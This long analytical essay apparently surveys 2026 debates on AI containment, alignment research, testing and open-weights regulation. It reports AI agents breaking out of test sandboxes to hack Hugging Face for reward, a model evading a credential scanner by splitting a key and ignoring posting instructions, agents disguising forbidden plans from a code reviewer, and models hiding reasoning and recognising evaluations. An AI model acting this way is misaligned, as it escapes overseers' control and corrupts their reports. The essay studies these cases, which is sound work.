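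The evidence does not show an AI trying to take power. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, said in an interview published that June that models would naturally learn to grab short-term rewards, since companies trained them on tasks of a week at most, and would not naturally develop ambitious long-term goals. The attack on Hugging Face looks much more like grabbing a short-term reward than like a bid for control. Alexander mentions a similar distinction between an AI that misbehaves and one that has left its developer's servers and is working to evade human control, which he credits to Samuel Hammond.

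Vivek Haldar calls the attack "a systems problem more than an alignment problem" in the subtitle of *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*. Both descriptions can be true, because the agents needed a reason to escape and a security hole to escape through, but they suggest different repairs. The quick failure of OpenAI's July repair favours Mowshowitz's view. However, OpenAI had closed only the holes it knew about and had not tried running the tests on machines with no outside connection.

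### The claim that containment proved unnecessary

Optimists can tell the history of containment differently: developers connected their models to the world, the models proved manageable, and so nobody needed containment. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a technical case for this optimism in *AI is easy to control* (2023), arguing that developers can shape a neural network's values through training and can inspect and adjust every part of it, which nobody can do with a human brain. Alexander describes a related belief, popular for several years, that language models have no goals and only imitate, so a model told to imitate a kind assistant will be kind.

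On this account, developers stopped isolating models once they learned that isolation was unnecessary. The dates don't fit very well, because OpenAI gave WebGPT access to the web in 2021, before anyone had much experience of connected models, and the reassuring experience came later. The commercial motive explains the decision better. But the optimists can fairly point out that the early chatbots were manageable, and that companies would have been slower to connect them if they had caused repeated disasters.

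*AI 2027*, a scenario Alexander helped write, called this good behaviour a temporary reprieve. It predicted that companies would want agents that could carry out long tasks, and that training for those tasks would bring back the goals that chatbots had lacked. The breaches of 2026 give this prediction considerable support. OpenAI's agents broke into another company while trying to do well on a test, so nobody can now say that models in general are manageable without isolation.

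Optimists can still claim that models usually behave well on ordinary requests. Mowshowitz grants that, as far as anyone knows, models do not typically break into websites when asked to recommend a place for lunch. Optimists could add that the July attack did little lasting damage. Alexander answers this kind of reassurance in *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* with the analogy of a hurricane whose first cloud brings only light rain. The analogy is fair if the danger grows as models improve, but Belrose and Pope could reply that developers' ability to correct the models may grow too.

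### What the argument assumes

None of these writers sets out the case for alignment as a formal argument. To get from the containment record to the conclusion that safety must come from what an AI wants, one needs roughly four premises:

1. Developers cannot withhold access from a useful AI at an acceptable cost.
2. They can align it.
3. They can verify that it is aligned before they deploy it.
4. Either every developer of powerful AI does this, or the aligned systems can protect people from the rest.

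The record bears mainly on access. The other premises need evidence about training, testing and competition, and 2026 produced some of each.

### How much access an AI needs

People who use an AI as an assistant usually want it to search the web, and those who use it as an agent want it to have much more access. The premise about access is therefore close to true for commercial products, but it is much weaker for the tests in which the breaches occurred. Readers of Mowshowitz and Alexander pointed out that a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars could copy in advance the outside software packages its agents use, then disconnect the machines from the internet. This would be slow and annoying, and Mowshowitz expects that companies won't do it, but it would be a smaller sacrifice than giving up the product.

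Some research may lose little without internet access. When Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to make other models less sycophantic, they removed parts of the set-up one at a time. Cutting off the internet did not detectably worsen the results, while removing a prepared literature survey worsened them by nearly nine percentage points. They ran each version only once, so this is weak evidence.

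One reader argued that sandboxes are the better investment. He said a model that behaves well in 99.9% of cases would be a great improvement on present ones, but would still misbehave a thousand times over a million training runs. If a sandbox independently stopped 99% of those attempts, only ten would get through. This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but in July the agents kept trying and told one another what they had found, so a single hole let hundreds of them out. Good alignment reduces the number of attempts on the sandbox, which is a reason to want both alignment and sandboxes.

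### Ten failures and a team of automated researchers

The best quantitative evidence that developers can align a model comes from the same project. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI systems could do alignment research. It covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy, power seeking, and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method and tried it on a small model for about half an hour on one GPU. The agents then saw the score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They were not allowed to copy behaviour from a stronger model or to use the test data.

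The score measures how much of the distance to perfect behaviour a method covers. On each benchmark, the share of the gap closed is

(score after training − score before) ÷ (1 − score before).

A model that improves from 0.40 to 0.85 has closed 75% of its gap to 1.0. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the shares with a geometric mean, which gives uneven results a lower score than an ordinary average would. For example, a method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of three gaps scores about 43% instead of 63%. A method scores zero if it leaves even one benchmark unimproved.

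According to Anthropic, where two of the three researchers work or hold a fellowship, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. The leading methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In almost every case, these methods reduced the bad behaviour in Petri, a tool that simulates conversations designed to provoke it, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

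The agents also did better than people. Twenty-eight safety researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method. On all seven failures the researchers worked on, the agents surpassed the best human proposal, taking 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic's summary gives 85% for the agents on deception and 20% for the humans. This comparison exaggerates the difference because the agents' figure is the best of more than 150 attempts in a run, averaged over several runs, while the humans' figure is the average for proposals from six people who could not see their scores and revise. Anthropic puts the agents' lead over the best human proposal at 20%.

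In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Within about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap with roughly 2,400 examples. The version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training closed 72%. The result is encouraging for anyone who hopes that each generation of AI can align the next, but Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same Petri audit that produced its score, and the early version had already received some alignment training.

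Chen and colleagues acknowledge limits to their results. An automated researcher needs a benchmark to improve on, and some failures are too new or too rare to have one. Others may appear only during days of independent work, so observing them would take many long runs. The researchers also did not test whether the gains last through extensive further training on other tasks, the kind of training that Alexander blames for the July attack. On Anthropic's blog, they called the work *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but the paper's title omits "Reliably" and limits the claim to "Well-characterized" failures.

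Their agents were not perfectly aligned either. The researchers caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had merely resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the AI that reviewed their code. Because the researchers did not want to rely on trust, their study of how to align AI depended on a form of containment, in which the operating system kept the hidden test data out of the agents' reach.

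### Testing models that recognise tests

A developer also has to know whether its training worked. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work alone for long periods, whose misbehaviour the company's usual tests had missed. In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on the company's internal Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on called for submissions on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox and then posted to GitHub. In another case, a scanner blocked the model from using a credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces that the scanner would not detect and rejoined them later.

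OpenAI paused access to the model and turned these failures into new tests. It found that its models tended to forget instructions during long tasks, and that training them to remember improved their behaviour. It also added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations, this system caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the missed cases to be low in severity, though in one of them the model issued a command that would have tried to stop every process it had permission to stop on its machine, but the command timed out.

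OpenAI concludes that "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior," so it does not claim that it can verify alignment before deployment. It proposes to release a model to a few people, watch it closely, and pause when something goes wrong. This is a sensible way to find mistakes that a company can survive, but it cannot replace verification if the first serious mistake is fatal, as Yudkowsky expects with a superintelligence. The proposal also brings back some containment, because a limited release with a monitor that can stop the model restricts what the model can reach.

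GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, made verification harder in one respect. OpenAI says that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and more likely to stay within its authorised scope. Its evidence includes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks. But Transformer, a publication about AI, points out that OpenAI also describes Astra as much harder to monitor, able to manipulate its visible reasoning to hide incriminating information, and remarkably aware of when it is being evaluated. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that a model can score better on alignment tests while its reasoning becomes harder to follow.

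Suppose one new model in five has a hidden tendency to exceed its instructions, and a company's tests catch 90% of these models and never reject a good one. About 2.4% of the models that pass will have the tendency. If some of the bad models recognise the tests and behave well during them, so that the company catches only half of them, the figure rises to about 11%. The company would see more models pass and might well conclude that its training had improved.

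Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute were less favorable to Astra than OpenAI's own. The Next Web reported that in the institute's simulations, with OpenAI's filters against hacking turned off, a pre-release version of Astra completed an attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Both results may be correct, because the institute and OpenAI tested different conditions. Astra could be better behaved in everyday work but more dangerous in a hacking exercise, partly because it is more capable of finishing an attack.

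Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in late September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor planned for October, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is good evidence that a company can still detect misalignment through testing and stop a release. It is also a warning that alignment can easily be lost, since OpenAI had presented staying in scope as one of Astra's strengths only weeks before.

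Researchers may find ways to check a model other than reading what it writes. Alexander describes a case in which Anthropic used an experimental tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Claude Mythos had come across the answers to a test, and the tool showed it considering how to hide this, unaware that anyone could see. One success doesn't establish how often the method would miss a deceptive model.

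Even leading developers disagree about when they know enough to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of its work on models in August, days after Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were solid enough to continue. Sam Altman explained that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outran safety and alignment. No outside body had a standard for judging which company was right.

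### The developers who do not succeed

Anyone who proposes alignment in place of containment has to explain how people would be safe from an AI that somebody else failed to align. If five companies build very powerful AI and each has an independent 90% chance of aligning it, the chance that all five succeed is only 59%. Mowshowitz considers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the most responsible developers. He expects open-weights models as capable as the one that attacked Hugging Face within a year, and in *AI #179 Part 2* he points out that nobody can build a kill switch into such models.

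One answer is that aligned AI systems will defend everyone else. They could search the world's software for flaws and repair them before a hostile system arrives. Christiano had something close to this in mind in 2022. Hugging Face used an open-weights Chinese model, GLM-5.2, after the July attack, and its chief executive shared commentary that called this a heroic stand. Alexander replies that the attackers had already taken what they wanted and left. GLM-5.2 examined the records and explained some technical details, but did not identify the culprit.

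Mowshowitz thinks attackers will keep the advantage even when both sides have equally good AI, because people will keep using weak passwords and leaving known holes open. Some programmers reply that every software flaw can be corrected, so defenders with enough AI labour might eventually fix them all. Both could be right at different times, but an advantage that defenders gain in ten years would not protect anyone from a hostile system next year.

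If defence is not enough, either the aligned developer must stop the others by force (a pivotal act) or governments must stop them by law. Alexander summarises how the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, classifies the options. Plan C is the only one that relies mainly on one developer getting alignment right. In it, one company gains a lead of one to six months and spends it on alignment research, which Alexander expects to be rushed and inadequate. In Plan B, a leading country sabotages its rivals. In Plan A, the leading countries agree to slow down and use the time to work on alignment with increasingly capable AI. In Plan S, they agree to stop improving AI altogether, and Plan D is to muddle through.

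Alexander thinks any one company's withdrawal from the race would slow progress by less than 10%, and might even speed it up if the company's staff and computing power went to the leader. He would rather have companies stay in business and lobby for a coordinated slowdown. *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace* offers no great plan for models that companies use only internally, but proposes that the law require outside auditors and records of what untested models do.

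Mowshowitz says that a developer with a sound model should hardly need its sandbox, but he still supports the kill-switch bill. He and Alexander both read the July attack as an alignment failure, and they favour restrictions because they do not expect every developer to solve alignment in time without them.

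## Mechanize's argument that AI cannot be held back

Restrictions can help only if someone can slow down a profitable technology, and the founders of Mechanize doubt that anyone can. Their company sells simulated workplaces, tests and training data that developers use to teach AI agents to do ordinary jobs. Its stated aim is to automate the entire economy. According to *You Better Mechanize*, a critique by Mowshowitz, the launch announcement estimated the potential market at about $60 trillion a year, the total earnings of the world's workers.

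In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity has very little control over which technologies it develops. They compare humanity to a stream that eventually reaches the valley floor, even if people put barriers in its way.

This is a version of technological determinism, which Tudge and Schmitt (2026), in *Acting Upon Us*, define as the idea that technology alone shapes society and, by extension, history. They report that scholars of science and technology have conclusively rejected it. That does not refute Mechanize's essay, which is mostly about whether society can choose its technology. Most specialists disagree with Mechanize on that question too, because they think society shapes technology, according to Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* But Barnett and his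 co-founders offer historical evidence, and one has to examine it before siding with the specialists.

### How the argument runs

The essay moves quickly between history and prediction. Its reasoning comes to this:

1. Every technology depends on earlier ones, and people invent it soon after they have what it requires. So humanity develops roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order, whatever it decides.
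2. People can hold a technology back if something else does the job about as well and almost as cheaply.
3. They cannot do without a technology that offers a quick, overwhelming advantage and has no substitute.
4. AI that fully replaces human workers offers such an advantage.
5. Full automation will therefore come, and because its benefits far exceed its costs, people should hasten it.

Barnett and colleagues argue that technologies arrive in a fixed order, citing inventions that several people made at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day in 1876. Isolated societies also arrived at similar solutions. When Hernán Cortés landed in 1519, the Aztecs had been cut off from Europe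 for more than 10,000 years, yet they had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax collectors.

Mechanize argues that governments could restrict nuclear power because it had substitutes, such as coal, oil, gas and dams. Nuclear weapons had no substitute, and many countries built them despite international efforts to prevent it. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, which would have given officials a back door, but the policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet. Mechanize also mentions the censorship of early printers, which failed to stop Protestantism, and Britain's ban on exporting industrial machinery, which failed to stop smugglers from carrying the designs abroad.

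AI could in principle do any task, so a country that rejected it would soon fall far behind. Barnett and his co-founders think agents that replace workers will outcompete tools that only assist them. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, but a factory could make a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms.

### Containment as a further example

AI containment would fit easily on the list in the essay by Barnett and his co-founders, though they do not mention it. Like the cleaner, the gatekeeper who reads everything a boxed AI writes limits how fast the work can go. Isolated AI was a poor substitute for connected AI because the access that made a system useful also made it hard to contain, so customers chose connected AI. Barnett (2026) comes close to this point in a comment beneath his essay *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, where he calls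 the usefulness and the danger of general-purpose agents "intrinsically linked".

The history of chatbots illustrates the pull of commercial incentives very well, but it is much weaker evidence that control fails, because nobody had tried to restrict the technology. In the cases of encryption, printing and machinery, governments imposed restrictions and people got round them.

The substitutes test also has a different result for sandboxes than for products. Some AI tests may work nearly as well on disconnected machines. If so, a rule requiring isolation for those tests should, by Mechanize's reasoning, be fairly easy to enforce. The essay would then justify giving up on isolated products while keeping isolated tests.

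### Whether the order is fixed

Luke Drago, who co-founded a company that builds AI meant to work for individual people, wrote the most detailed reply. His *Technocalvinism* likens the essay to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. Drago argues that the wheel, which Barnett and his co-founders list among the inventions that isolated societies arrived at independently, is a poor example. People in Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but not on carts, although the Maya built a nearly straight road more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of suitable animals, but Drago answers that people could have pushed wheelbarrows. He adds that the Romans' formula for concrete was lost for almost two thousand years.

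A defender of the essay can answer that Mexico now has wheels. Drago objects that a theory that allows unlimited time for each invention can never be wrong. Such a theory is also of little use to anyone deciding about AI, because an order of inventions that holds only over many centuries is compatible with full automation in either 2035 or 2235.

Simultaneous invention supports a narrower claim, that one inventor's restraint changes little. If Hall had given up in 1886, the world would still have had cheap aluminium from Héroult. Yudkowsky says much the same about a single cautious AI company. But nobody was trying to stop both men, so their success doesn't show what would have happened under a rule that bound them both.

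Barnett and colleagues estimate that the computing power needed to train a model like GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. They cite this to show how soon inventions follow once they become possible. But if the timing depends largely on computing power, their example also suggests that governments can delay AI development by limiting computing power, as MIRI's draft agreement proposes.

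Another critic, writing on LessWrong, answers that one person can sometimes change history. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm, and may have prevented a nuclear war by not reporting it as an attack. The example is good evidence that individuals matter, but it doesn't show that they can choose which technologies exist, since Petrov influenced only how people used missiles that had already been built.

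### Where substitutes come from

The essay begins with a claim about technology in general and ends with one about technologies that bring overwhelming advantages. Drago notices this change and thinks even the narrower claim fails. For a long time nothing could compete with coal and oil on price. Solar and wind power became competitive because governments and investors, worried about the climate, wanted a substitute and funded both for years before either made economic sense.

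If Drago is right, the lack of a substitute today doesn't prove that a technology is beyond control. He wants investors to fund alternatives in AI, as they did in energy. These could include tools that make human workers more productive and powerful systems confined to one field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Barnett rejected a similar suggestion from a reader in March 2026. He expects AlphaFold to do far less for human health than general-purpose agents will, because medical progress depends on whole industries as well as on discoveries. He writes that more spending on medical research in 1925 would not have produced MRI scanners, which needed large plants for liquefying helium. This is a serious objection. If it holds, narrow systems are less useful than general agents, roughly as oracles were less useful than connected chatbots.

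But the same point about industries weakens the essay's claim that AI's advantages will come quickly. If new cures can't be delivered until factories and clinics are built, a country that adopts powerful agents a few years late may lose less than Barnett and his co-founders suggest. They would presumably reply that the agents will build the factories and clinics too.

### Human cloning

Cloning is an apparent counterexample because, according to the essay, it became technically feasible about a generation ago and humanity has not gone ahead with it. Barnett and his co-founders respond that cloning would take many decades, if not centuries, to give anyone a meaningful competitive advantage. One generation of restraint is therefore weak evidence that people could resist a technology that offers immediate benefits.

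This answer is better than an excuse invented after the fact, because a cloned child takes about twenty years to grow up, and anyone could have predicted before the first ban that cloning would bring no quick reward. But it makes it hard to say what would count against the theory. If people hold a technology back, its advantages are judged too small or too slow, and otherwise they are judged large enough, so either outcome fits. Drago therefore calls the position unfalsifiable.

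Barnett and his co-founders could answer the charge by stating beforehand how large and how quick an advantage has to be, then listing every technology that meets the standard and counting how often governments restrained one. Instead they give a handful of failures without explaining how they chose them. Even the classification of cloning is open to dispute. One commenter on LessWrong thought that millions of copies of a mathematician such as John von Neumann would probably be an immense advantage.

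The essay also treats a generation as a short time. It is short in a history of civilisation, but long for people who want to delay AI. Most advocates of a pause would be delighted if restraint on AI lasted as long as restraint on cloning already has. Barnett and his co-founders could fairly respond that the pressure to build AI is far stronger than the pressure to clone, so the same restraint would fail much sooner.

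### What the essay concedes

Barnett and colleagues grant that "delaying or regulating its use may be possible" even when a technology offers overwhelming advantages, but they think humanity cannot forgo such a technology entirely.

With that concession, the essay supports the claim that permanently prohibiting AI would be futile, but not that regulating it would be. Most of the restrictions proposed after the 2026 breaches, such as audits and incident reports, do not require anyone to forgo AI. Nothing in the history of aluminium or the telephone suggests that such rules would fail. Even MIRI's draft agreement is a very long delay rather than a permanent ban, since its drafters would lift the restrictions once alignment research had proved successful.

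The essay's main example, nuclear weapons, supports the same conclusion. A commenter on LessWrong observed that the world has fewer of them than at the height of the Cold War and that states have refrained from using them. Efforts to avoid nuclear war have so far succeeded, even though efforts to rid the world of the bomb have failed. Encryption is a better example of futile control because officials wanted to stop software from spreading and it spread anyway, which is also the worry about AI models that anyone can download.

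A defender could plausibly extend the argument from prohibition to expensive rules that one country adopts alone. If a country that rejects AI falls far behind, a country whose rules halve the speed of its AI industry should fall some way behind, and its government will come under pressure to drop the rules. The extension is much less plausible for a duty to report incidents, which costs little, or for limits that the main rivals have all accepted.

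### Whether to hasten what is coming

Even if something is bound to happen, that is no reason to make it happen sooner. A participant in the LessWrong debate compared the situation to a car travelling at sixty miles an hour. Even if the car is certain to stop, its passengers will care whether it brakes gently or hits a wall.

*Water Above the Ocean* develops this objection sympathetically. Its author is also a technological determinist, who believes that how a society produces its goods largely predicts what it will be like. But the author points out that much of the world's water is not in the sea. Some sits in mountain lakes, and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. Even when an outcome is inevitable, how it comes about matters. Britain was always going to lose its empire, but Canada and Australia became independent slowly and calmly, while in India millions of people lost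 their homes and hundreds of thousands died. The author does not want America to halt AI development unilaterally, and hopes that democracies will pass wise laws about the gravest risks. But the author argues that people who speed the technology up leave everyone else less time to prepare, and should defend that choice instead of posing as "innocent agents of gravity".

Mechanize wants to bring about full automation as soon as possible, so its business depends on the date being movable. If a start-up can bring that date forward, governments acting together can presumably push it back. Delay is harder, though, because a company can speed up by itself, while a lasting delay needs the agreement of everyone able to continue. Drago suspects that the talk of inevitability is partly a recruiting pitch, and the essay does end with an advertisement for software engineers. That motive may explain why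 Mechanize wrote the essay, but it has no bearing on whether the argument is right.

The case for haste also depends on how near superintelligence is. In the podcast interview that *You Better Mechanize* discusses, Besiroglu and Erdil did not expect an AI that could do everything a remote worker does until the early 2040s. Mowshowitz grants that hurrying the automation of ordinary jobs could make sense on such a forecast. If superintelligence is much closer, that work uses up time people need to make superintelligence safe.

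The essay covers the benefits of automation only in a short passage near the end, mostly about medical cures and greater happiness. Two weeks later, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) made a fuller case in *Life after work*. They accept that full automation could push wages below what a person needs to survive. Barnett had already argued this in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, where he also noted that people could live on dividends, welfare and charity. *Life after work* presents Qatar as a model. Its citizens make up about 6% of the workforce and receive generous state benefits, while migrants do nearly all the work. Barnett and his coauthors calculate that if automation raised American output and tax revenue tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

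Drago replies that many other oil-rich states have left their people poor, because rulers who don't need their citizens' labour have little reason to look after them. Barnett and colleagues think democracies will share the wealth, and point out that governments already redistribute on a huge scale even though the rich have an obvious incentive to prevent it. This is a fair point, but it fits poorly with their other essay, which argues that economic incentives defeat almost every attempt to control technology.

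Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, objects that the argument from inevitability ignores human agency. He says humanity is bad at acting together now but could improve, and a civilisation that acted deliberately could choose its own technologies. A sceptical reader replied that such a civilisation might be centuries away, far too late to help with AI. Barnett answered in the same thread, but defended acceleration rather than inevitability. He wrote that faster AI could save billions of lives through medicine, while a violent seizure of power by AI systems is unlikely and a pause would not reduce the risk much. He considers a peaceful transfer of power, in which AI systems gain legal rights and humans gradually hand over control, probably good or at least neutral. Readers who would regard that outcome as a disaster have a further reason to reject his case for haste, even if they accept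 all the argument's claims about the history of technology.

Barnett's doubts about a pause come from his view of how technologies become safe. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that engineers made cars and aeroplanes safer by putting them into use, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. They add that people often give AI systems new tools and powers, yet rarely if ever catch them plotting to kill everyone. They treat this retreat from containment as evidence that AI is manageable.

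They wrote this before the breaches of 2026, which do not refute it. OpenAI's agents were trying to get a good score, and the essay had named reward hacking as one of the more plausible risks. But learning from mistakes takes time, as OpenAI's hasty repair of its sandbox in July showed. A slower pace would give engineers longer to understand one failure before they build the next model. A reader of Barnett's 2026 essay similarly argued that people adapt more easily to gradual change than to very rapid change. The argument from experience is a good reason to deploy AI systems, but not a reason to deploy them quickly.

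In that essay, Barnett treats delay as possible and asks when it would be worthwhile. He would accept a one-year delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but would refuse a ten-year delay to cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI-driven medicine might have saved would die in that time. On his figures, a year of delay means up to 100 million such deaths, or 1.25% of the eight billion people now alive. If only those eight billion count, a one-year delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1.25 percentage points.

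Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, while Barnett believes that a pause would achieve less. They disagree about what researchers would accomplish in that time, and the record of past inventions can't settle the question. Barnett has also described acceleration as morally acceptable "as long as it's paired with adequate safety measures". Companies in a race may neglect such measures, so his condition is hard to meet unless somebody can enforce it.

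## Open weights as an argument that regulation cannot work

A government can make a company keep up its safety measures only while the company controls its model. A developer that publishes open weights, meaning model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify, gives up that control permanently because it can't recall the copies. Its filters and monitoring run on its own servers, so downloaded copies don't have them. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Retraining isn't always necessary. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and testers got past this by trying again a few times.

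Opponents of AI regulation use these facts to argue that it cannot work. A national law binds companies within its reach, but it does not stop a foreign developer from publishing model weights or a criminal from downloading them. If American rules slow down OpenAI and Anthropic, people will turn to models that no American regulator controls. In July 2026, when the US government was considering action against Chinese models, a coalition of small technology companies told it that restricting access "wouldn't stop their proliferation" but would weaken American start-ups, according to The Week's *AI*.

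The first half of that sentence is a claim about futility and the second half a claim about cost. Thorbecke makes both claims too in *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI*, a Bloomberg Opinion column, but is more exact about what would be futile. Thorbecke says an American ban would not reduce the threat of cyberattacks, because everyone else in the world could still get the models.

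### David Sacks and Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a model that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, set off this dispute. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and beat the leading products of Anthropic and OpenAI in blind tests of front-end coding (programming the part of a website that users see). Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July.

David Sacks, an investor who had been President Trump's "AI czar" and still co-chaired his council of science advisers, responded on 17 July in a post on X. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* quotes him as writing that America was "tying itself in knots" with bans on new data centres and a push for federal agencies to approve models before release. He warned that other countries "won't play by our rules" if Americans slow themselves down.

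Sacks worries that American companies would obey an American rule and lose ground in the race with China. Fox Business' *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* reports that he made much the same argument in June, when he warned against "an FDA for AI" because the United States was only six to nine months ahead of China and "every month counts". The Axios article also says that American regulators cannot directly control a Chinese open-weights release, but that point is Axios's own. Citing Sacks for the claim that regulation is unenforceable adds a premise he did not state in that post.

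He came closer to it on the *All-In* podcast. In *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), he explains that once the weights are public, developers anywhere can legally download a model, modify it and run it on their own machines without sending data to China. But he used this to argue that the model is then no longer Chinese, and that Americans should be free to build on it. Two American start-ups, Cursor and Thinking Machines, had taken Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 and trained it further. He said that treating such models as stolen goods would "put a dagger through the heart of the entire American open source ecosystem". A rule could only do that if American companies complied with it, so his complaint is that the rule would restrict the wrong people.

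Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, described how a restriction might work without blocking any downloads. In News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026), he imagines the Federal Reserve issuing a bulletin that says Chinese models may contain back doors, which would lead regulated companies to avoid them. Ball later said he was predicting this, not recommending it. Sacks called the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" completely unacceptable. Whether a rule is futile depends on its purpose. Such a bulletin might well keep American banks from using Chinese models, but it would not deter someone who wanted to use one to break into a bank.

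K3 is weak evidence even for the claim about competition. Marcus, in *An open letter to David Sacks*, replied that China was closing the gap, but not because America had too much AI regulation. American developers were working under few binding federal rules. Trump's June arrangement for showing advanced models to the government before release was voluntary, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August that it did not seem to cover open models. Moonshot therefore caught up, on some tasks, with companies that were mostly free to move as fast as they liked. A slow approval system might still make things worse for them, as Sacks fears, but nobody had tried one. Sacks also leaves room for "addressing risks in a targeted way", so he can hardly think all regulation is futile.

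### Howard's earlier and stronger version

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, had made this claim about enforcement explicitly three years earlier. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responded to a white paper that proposed safety standards for developers of the most capable models and ways to make them comply. Howard called this attempt to control AI "pointless and ineffective".

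Howard reasoned that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, can always be used for harm, so a regulator who wants to rule out misuse must keep the model itself from the public and allow access only through a narrow service such as ChatGPT. But if AI becomes very powerful, everyone who cares about money or power will want the full model. The weights are only numbers, and thieves can copy them after bribing or blackmailing an employee. Richer organisations can train their own models for about $100 million. Howard thought limits on computing power would also fail, because people around the world could connect their machines over the internet, and gamers owned more processing capacity than AI developers.

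The point about copying has held up better than the one about computing power. The strong open models in a table published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, come from companies such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, not from volunteers with gaming computers. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train. Sixteen H100 chips, the largest group that MIRI's draft agreement would leave unmonitored, would need about 23 years to do that many operations at half their rated speed. Gamers may together own enough chips, but organising them over home internet connections would be difficult, as Howard himself said.

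His claim that regulation is futile covers only rules about developing models, and he supported some rules about using them. He wanted governments to regulate high-risk applications, hold people who misuse a model liable, and require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also preferred securing dangerous equipment, such as machines that print DNA, to policing every computer.

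This claim is in some tension with Howard's greater fear, that licensing would concentrate power in a few companies, because a licence that had no effect could not concentrate power. Howard can answer that licensing would shut out the law-abiding public while thieves, states and large firms still got access. That answer is coherent, but it implies that licensing would reduce the number of people with full access, which may be worthwhile to someone worried about amateur criminals.

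Howard also argued that developing a model "cannot be a harmful activity", since models do no harm until somebody uses them. The attack on Hugging Face counts against this because it happened during a test. Howard could reply that testing a model is using it, but then his rules for use would have to cover what happens inside laboratories, which is most of what the white paper's supporters asked for.

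### How far behind the open models are

The argument is strongest if open models match the leading models almost immediately. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that open models had lagged by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests of ability. In October 2025, it had found a lag of about three months.

AISI measured hacking skill separately because that is where open releases currently worry governments most. It compared GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also tested the models in mock company networks, where an attacker has to find its own way from one machine to the next. One network requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Claude Opus 4.5,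 which was nearly seven months older. By July the gap had narrowed to between four and seven months, from the six to ten that AISI had measured for most of 2025.

It is unclear whether the gap is still narrowing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open model. Epoch and AISI use different tests, so their figures don't show that the gap has widened again. Kimi K3 was less impressive at hacking than at web design. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested it jointly, it did better than GLM-5.2 but far worse than the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It also did not refuse to help with attacks.

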